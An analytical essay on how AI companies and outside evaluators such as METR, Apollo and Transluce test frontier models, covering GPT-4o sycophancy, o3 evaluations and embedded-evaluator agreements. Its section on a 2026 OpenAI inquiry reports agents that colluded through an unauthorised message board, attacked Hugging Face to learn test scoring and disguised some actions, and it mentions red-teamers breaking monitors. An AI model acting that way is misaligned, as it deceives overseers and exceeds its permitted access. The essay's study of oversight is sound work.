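On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what the company knew before the release.

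Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. So did those of an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was to trust the results of the automated tests and the A/B test over the staff's impressions (Willison, 2025).

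DeAngelo's definition of audit quality does not cover what happens after the auditor reports a problem. At OpenAI, some testers noticed something and reported it, but the people in charge of the launch gave it too little weight. Better access or more honest testers would not have prevented that.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judged the A/B test results partly by the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both. None of the automated tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process didn't yet include their work.

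The testers can easily get too much credit in hindsight. They didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have about a 23% chance of a serious fault, compared with 10% for updates overall. That would justify another week of testing, though probably not cancelling the launch.

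After two days of monitoring the release, including feedback from users, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. These users had no inside knowledge, but there were many of them, and OpenAI heard from them only after the update had reached everyone. It has since said it would let some volunteers try certain updates before launch, and would block a launch over a problem with the model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

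### METR's short test of o3

The insiders and outsiders who tested OpenAI's o3 model differed mainly in how much time they had. METR published its evaluation on 16 April 2025. It had done the work in "a relatively short time" and had given the model only simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, and warned that testing a model's abilities before release wasn't enough to manage its risks.

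OpenAI's own team tested versions of o3 throughout training. In its system card, the document a company publishes about a model's tests, OpenAI concluded that o3 fell below its "High" threshold for dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI systems. It also cautioned that its own and its partners' tests gave only a lower bound on what the model could do. OpenAI and the outside reviewers therefore agreed about the main weakness of their evidence, though a lower bound from months of testing is much more informative than one from a rushed review.

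OpenAI's results also show how much a score can depend on which version of a model is tested. In one test, models had to find mistakes in 108 laboratory protocols. The median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%. Every version of o3 and o4-mini (a smaller model released with it) scored lower, except a helpful-only o3 that could browse the internet. An outsider who had only the launch version would have concluded that o3 was worse than a typical expert. But the higher score may be inflated, because OpenAI adapted the questions from a published set and a model that can browse might find discussions of the answers.

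Company teams don't always test the version of a model that customers get. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported criticism of OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", which are intermediate versions of models that it went on developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which other models solved about 2%. Third parties later got a lower score, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes. OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound, because the company had let the model use a lot of computing power on each problem.

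A company gains from a high score on mathematics tests, while a high score on bioweapons tests can bring extra safeguards and delay. It therefore has a reason to work hard on elicitation for mathematics and to stop early for bioweapons. OpenAI's system card for o3 doesn't suggest that the company did this, since it describes special training and prompting meant to raise the scores on dangerous tasks. But an outsider could check by repeating both kinds of test with equal effort.

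### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The testers knew how such models work and what usually goes wrong with them, but they worked for a competitor. Each company switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and OpenAI otherwise accessed Claude through the same public interface as any customer.

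OpenAI (2025) found strengths and weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4:

- They were very good at keeping a secret password and at obeying the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- In a test of factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models refused less often but made up more answers.
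- Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming overall.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company considered any of the models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

These results don't look like an attempt to damage a rival. In one jailbreak scenario, OpenAI reported that Claude did about as well as o3 once it had allowed for the AI grader's mistakes. A hostile tester could have left those mistakes in. OpenAI may have been honest, but it also knew that Anthropic could rerun the tests on its own models and was about to publish its own results. Each company could punish an unfair report, and each had an equally good reason to go easy on the other. In Tirole's model, supervisors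 and workers trade favours under similar conditions.

Little depended on the outcome, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared on 27 August. A cross-evaluation that could delay a competitor's next launch would be a much harder test of the companies' fairness.

OpenAI warned readers against directly comparing the companies' models, partly because it was so familiar with its own. One of its tests, which replayed conversations in which red-teamers had persuaded particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, shows how familiarity can distort a comparison. If two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all possible attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated, about ten of every 100 attacks that worked on the first will work on the second. The second will then look ten times as robust, although the two are equally robust. The bias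 in OpenAI's test favoured Claude, but it must have been much smaller than in this example, since o3 did nearly as well as Claude.

OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched its own research priorities. This may be because OpenAI's internal tests were already good, or because the two companies' staff have similar training and share blind spots. The most useful additions were probably Anthropic's tests in areas OpenAI didn't prioritise, such as whistleblowing, conversations about spirituality, and bizarre behaviour. This gives some support for letting outsiders bring their own tests instead of repeating the company's.

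### Reviews of a company's argument

METR has also reviewed companies' methods and arguments without testing the model from scratch. For example, METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment on gpt-oss to the company's researchers and its internal safety advisory group. The arrangement was a good way to improve the experiment but a weak way to inform the public, because OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope and METR needed its approval to publish a summary.

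Five days after that summary, on 28 October 2025, METR published a review of a pilot risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR agreed after reading an unredacted version of the report, sending follow-up questions and interviewing employees. In one case, its questions helped Anthropic notice that staff had misunderstood one another about whether some training methods might make the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. An outside reviewer can discover such misunderstandings by putting the same question to several employees, even though each may know more than the reviewer about their own part of the system.

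METR also had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust. It said its methods would not have worked against a company trying to game the review.

The next review was more critical of Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR reviewed this section using some non-public material and found two problems with the survey.

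First, Anthropic had miscounted. One person had left a question unanswered, and Anthropic's summary treated the blank as a "no".

One blank answer makes little difference to the statistics. Suppose 15 people answer "no" and a sixteenth leaves the question blank. If the 15 are a random sample, the share of all staff who would say "yes" could still be as high as about 18% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Counting the blank as a sixteenth "no" lowers this limit only to about 17%. But people don't always leave blanks at random. Someone who finds the question hard may be the person who has seen the model do something impressive, and a single "yes" would rule out the claim that nobody said so. The mistake also favoured the conclusion Anthropic was arguing for. It could easily have been innocent, though motivated reasoning would produce the same kind of mistake.

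The survey had a second problem, which a correct count would not have fixed. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from this sort of survey. Employees use the model every day, which gives them knowledge that no outside reviewer could match, but a badly designed questionnaire captures little of it.

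METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, and its argument didn't cover the possibility that a model could contribute to the same danger well before that point by making AI research much faster.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of anyone using it to do so.

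Weaknesses in a company's argument matter most for its next model. Some of the evidence that reassured METR exists only because people had been using Opus 4.6 for a while, and a company won't have that kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a new model. If the new model is more capable, the conclusion may also no longer be true, and the company couldn't tell that from a weak argument. A reviewer who reports only whether they agree with the conclusion would hide this problem.

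Anthropic planned to revise the report in response to METR's review. METR published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended that readers use the original, because it describes the document Anthropic first sent. If METR had published only the updated version, readers would have seen an approving review of a corrected report, without knowing how much METR's feedback had changed it.

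### Six days at OpenAI

The most intensive outside inquiry of this period followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records the inquiry's terms and timeline in enough detail to show how access changed the findings.

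OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. A "yes" would suit OpenAI because it would shift some of the blame to a test that others had designed, but it also seems to be true. The test's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the permitted way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

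The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data rather than search its systems themselves.

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. At the start, it gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more on each visit:

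| Visit (2026) | Transcripts available | Share of relevant activity covered | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, as later measured | Kinds of messages and the agents' attitude to ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Over 90% | A connected account of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that some had falsified parts of their own records |

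OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the break-in. This is a sensible way to study those steps, but it tends to miss what the company doesn't already know about. On the second visit, the investigators tested the collection by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking in it for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. With so few messages, the true share of attack messages whose author was in the collection could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even 48% would mean that most of the activity was missing.

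OpenAI searched again and found who wrote six of the 15 messages. It repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced about 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators could link 99 of a final sample of 100 messages to an agent in the new set, which gave them good reason to trust it.

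If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its public report would have been accurate but missed much of what mattered. The investigators eventually found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack was aimed mostly at learning how the test was scored, and stealing the answers seemed to be a lesser aim. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had successfully disguised, all of them small trials.

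OpenAI deserves some credit for this result. It could have refused to share the larger data set, and METR described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. The outside reviewers helped mainly by repeatedly asking what share of the evidence they had, which the insiders then supplemented by retrieving the rest. Neither group could have produced the final account as quickly alone.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for their tools too. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so AI agents did most of the reading and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the analysing agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials and given a malicious code change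 an innocent description, and the analysing agents didn't clearly call this deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but couldn't rule them out. Using a rival company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, though OpenAI would presumably have hesitated to send its internal records to a competitor.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The company has said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't examine either claim. They also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. On those questions, the public had only OpenAI's account. The Decoder reported that METR had said a full investigation, including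 the root causes, could take weeks or months.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was less restrained in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident a "major warning shot" and perhaps the last one, a kind of judgement that none of the seven questions asked for.

### What METR says about its own judgement

METR has twice admitted that a relationship affected its work, which evaluators rarely do. In its account of the Hugging Face inquiry, METR wrote that it depends on good relations with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report to OpenAI had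 over 100.

METR had made a similar disclosure in May 2026 about its risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But METR seldom contested redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment.

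METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, and its openness about the pressure makes that assurance more credible. However, the agents in the company-valuation experiment greatly underestimated their own bias, and evaluators may do the same. METR's statements are good evidence that relationships affect what evaluators publish, but weak evidence that the effect is limited to tone and detail.

Some of the omissions are defensible, because any careful evaluator would drop a claim that is both shaky and irrelevant. But evaluators decide what counts as shaky, and they may apply a stricter standard to claims that would annoy a company whose cooperation they need next year. Readers could better judge whether this happens if METR published how many claims it dropped and why, even without the claims.

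METR also let each company leave the May exercise silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. A company that left after seeing an alarming draft would look the same as one that never took part, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out, and it is harder for them to treat a company's silence as a bad sign. METR offered the exit to keep the companies willing to cooperate, and without it there might have been fewer participants or no exercise at all. However, companies with bad results had more reason to use it than companies with good results.

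### Who gets compared

Companies decided whether most of these comparisons would take place, which limits what anyone can learn from them. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 evaluations between March 2023 and November 2025, ten of them done in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. All the listed evaluations of leading American models were done with companies that agreed to work with METR.

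Suppose a company has ten models, eight of them clearly safe and two doubtful, and it invites reviewers to examine only the safe ones. The reviewers will agree with the company every time. An observer might conclude that internal teams are reliable and outside review is unnecessary, although no outsider has seen the two models for which review was most likely to matter. A company might instead ask for help mainly with its hardest problems, which would make its staff look worse than they usually are.

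No law required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Goyal and colleagues point out that the inquiry was the only external one, and that the incident didn't trigger California's reporting rules, which cover a narrow set of "critical safety incidents". If OpenAI had invited nobody, there would be no outside findings to compare with its own.

The published cases also involve very few reviewers. METR took part in nearly all of them, so the effects of its habits are hard to separate from the effects of being an outsider. Its November 2026 reports don't change that. A different organisation with the same access might have pushed harder on redactions or missed the gap in OpenAI's transcripts.

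Events have also settled very few of the disagreements. Within days of the launch, users showed that the uneasy GPT-4o testers were right. Nobody has had a similar chance to learn whether o3 was below OpenAI's thresholds. For Opus 4.6, the company and its reviewer reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and the absence of a catastrophe can't show whose reasons were better.

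## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the outsiders who reviewed the same AI models as company staff in 2025 and 2026 visited for a few days or read what the company sent them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage that Gyges quotes. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this without waiting for anyone else. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same kind of access.

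Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research had reasons to welcome the pledges. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they had too little access or money, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

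### The argument over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had still sought a lot of control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of them described two possible precautions: having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

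Both precautions have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague listens. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time protects secrets better, but then nobody can directly compare how two companies handle the same problem.

A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect is often the information that matters for judging risk. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether AI is speeding up a company's research has to rule out that the company simply bought more chips. To do that, the evaluator needs to know how fast the company's training compute is growing, which a competitor would also want to know. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of information it considers commercially sensitive.

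Reuters relied on anonymous accounts of unfinished talks, which can't establish who asked for what, or how firmly. Two days after the story appeared, Anthropic announced terms that gave it no veto over METR's reports. Anthropic may have conceded the point, or Reuters may have described an early bargaining position.

### What the agreements allow

Since October, six METR staff have had company hardware, desks at Anthropic and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories. It gives less access and weaker rights to publish to its other evaluators, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal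 AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and, in OpenAI's words, gets "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted by the AI commentator Mowshowitz, 2026, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research and Transluce published their own detailed terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

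| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records, monitoring data and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |
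| Payment | None, but free use of models | Unclear | None, but free computing |
| Who sets the questions | METR controlled the methods of its November assessment | Four claims agreed in advance | Agreed in advance: how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Any non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
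| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI may request one | None mentioned, though OpenAI sees the report before release |
| What employees say | Unclear | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | Unclear |

Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish a claim solely on an OpenAI employee's word. It has to establish the fact independently or get a formal attestation, in which OpenAI itself vouches for the statement. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in October, for example, Apollo could try to confirm this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

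The rule is sensible because an engineer can be wrong about a system that someone else runs, and METR's questions at Anthropic had already uncovered such misunderstandings. An attestation also commits the company, which can't later blame a confused employee. But the rule is most restrictive for unwritten knowledge, which logs rarely record and which is a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. A request for attestation might also help OpenAI identify who had talked, and employees there have reason to worry about this because the company dismissed METR's main contact.

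Apollo's right to report a refusal partly makes up for this, because readers can treat a refusal as a bad sign. A refusal is less informative if OpenAI also refuses harmless requests, for example because its lawyers are reluctant to attest to anything.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI allows some findings to reach the people who need to act on them but not the public. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models, which outsiders could already test to some extent. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee directly. This is better protection than Boeing's delegates had, as long as the committee is willing to overrule OpenAI's managers. Transluce has promised to publish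 what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. The scope is narrow, but within it METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the monitors in an earlier test and found several new vulnerabilities. A narrow scope can therefore work well when evaluators have deep access to what they are testing and make no claims about anything else.

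### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first big test of embedding was an investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. An AI system that helps build its successor could leave less time to check either system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, along with a shorter review of what Anthropic had said on the subject in August.

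METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks of work. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it mostly analyzed Anthropic's evidence, using interviews to help interpret it.

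Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR said a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. Summaries mostly left out these qualifications. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

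Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies'.

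Inside access clearly helped METR interpret the scores. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this explanation fails once METR's graph includes the unreleased models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could date the unreleased ones. The estimate changed much less than the interpretation, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's earlier publications to about 1.9.

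METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current increase, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

Employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey in May. Still, the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Suppose 55% of the time a project takes is work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other 45% is waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't shorten. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or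 about half, of its original time, so the company would move only about twice as fast even if every employee accurately reported a twelvefold gain.

### What Anthropic told METR but not the public

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

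The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But if the uncertainty about the true figure is normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the figure exceeds two is about 46%. If Anthropic was right that the estimate was too high, and the centre should be 1.85, the chance is still about 31%. Someone who read "not yet" would probably guess a much lower chance.

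Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, apparently at roughly a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had read her colleagues' report, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the models seemed to have crossed it already.

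An early-warning threshold is much less useful if a company treats a near tie as a clear "not yet". Anthropic could reply that it has to set the threshold somewhere and that its best estimate fell below it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements, so the ordinary tests can't settle the matter.

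This disagreement is good evidence that access is valuable. In May, METR had found flaws in Anthropic's argument by checking how the company summarised and interpreted its survey. But even a careful reader of the public August report could not have learned from it that the company privately considered a factor above two plausible. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR the less flattering version, knowing that METR planned to publish a review.

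### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

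*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming conclusion in the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, outsiders can't examine much of the bottleneck analysis behind it.

Because of the redactions, readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's report, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it all together. If the evidence had one obvious meaning, METR's account would be almost as useful as the evidence itself. Independent readers are most useful here because the answer depends on judgement, and the experiments on forensic experts found more bias where the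 scoring was more subjective.

It isn't obvious which way a biased evaluator would have leaned. A finding of rapid acceleration contradicted the impression Anthropic gave in August, but it also supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, and might impress investors. People who work on AI risk might also expect to find acceleration. However, Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected much, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The evidence apparently changed their minds, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

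Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their AI research. That is some reason not to publish the details, since doing so would worsen the danger METR was investigating, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from everyone.

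On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. White did not offer the committee a confidential reading instead. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the information from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

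Anthropic made these redactions under a right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR had begun the assessment two months before that announcement. METR published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October, also under an agreement that predated the new terms. The review disclosed that Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments.

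The review that Anthropic had the power to suppress appeared intact, while the November assessment lost much of its evidence. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and saw far less that a competitor would want. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom, because an evaluator with deeper access will tend to have more removed and may still tell the public more.

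The October terms might not have preserved the missing evidence, because Anthropic could remove much of the same material again if one of the narrow categories covers compute and training information. METR's next capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), doesn't help settle this because it used only public models. The real test will be the first risk assessment that METR completes entirely under the new terms.

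### Friends, free computing and paid evaluators

Gyges wrote in September that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that presenting it as one looked like an attempt to avoid real oversight. Gyges based this partly on METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, Gyges argues, and METR would probably have to step aside under the same rules.

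METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. The experiments on disclosure give little reason to think this is enough. However, accountants' rules assume that a client can find another qualified accountant, and excluding everyone with friends at AI companies might exclude most of the people who can do the work. The November review is also some evidence against Gyges, since METR publicly doubted Anthropic's judgement about its own threshold. It isn't very strong, because Anthropic had privately admitted most of what METR said.

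The complaint about staffing is easier to check. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership, so placing six people in one company takes up the equivalent of about a quarter of its technical staff. METR also has to staff its work at OpenAI and continue its own research. It can afford to hire, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few people can do this work.

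Gyges's best argument is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank can't expel its examiners, but Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. Anthropic made the commitment publicly, so ending the arrangement would embarrass it, which gives METR some protection. But a company with something terrible to hide might prefer the embarrassment, so the protection is weakest when METR most needs it. METR would also lose something by leaving, so Anthropic may never have to threaten it.

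Money is less of a problem for METR than for most evaluators. METR is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it makes "significant" use of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could disrupt more than one project.

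METR could reply that it has to use Anthropic's models to analyse Anthropic's confidential data, which can't leave the company. It could add that charging for this use would only move money from its donors to Anthropic, but neither reason applies to tokens for unrelated research. METR's Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 worth of tokens, less than 1% of the $71 million, so METR could probably pay for some of its own use. Publishing the yearly value of the free tokens from each company would let readers judge how much METR depends on them.

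Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the technology.

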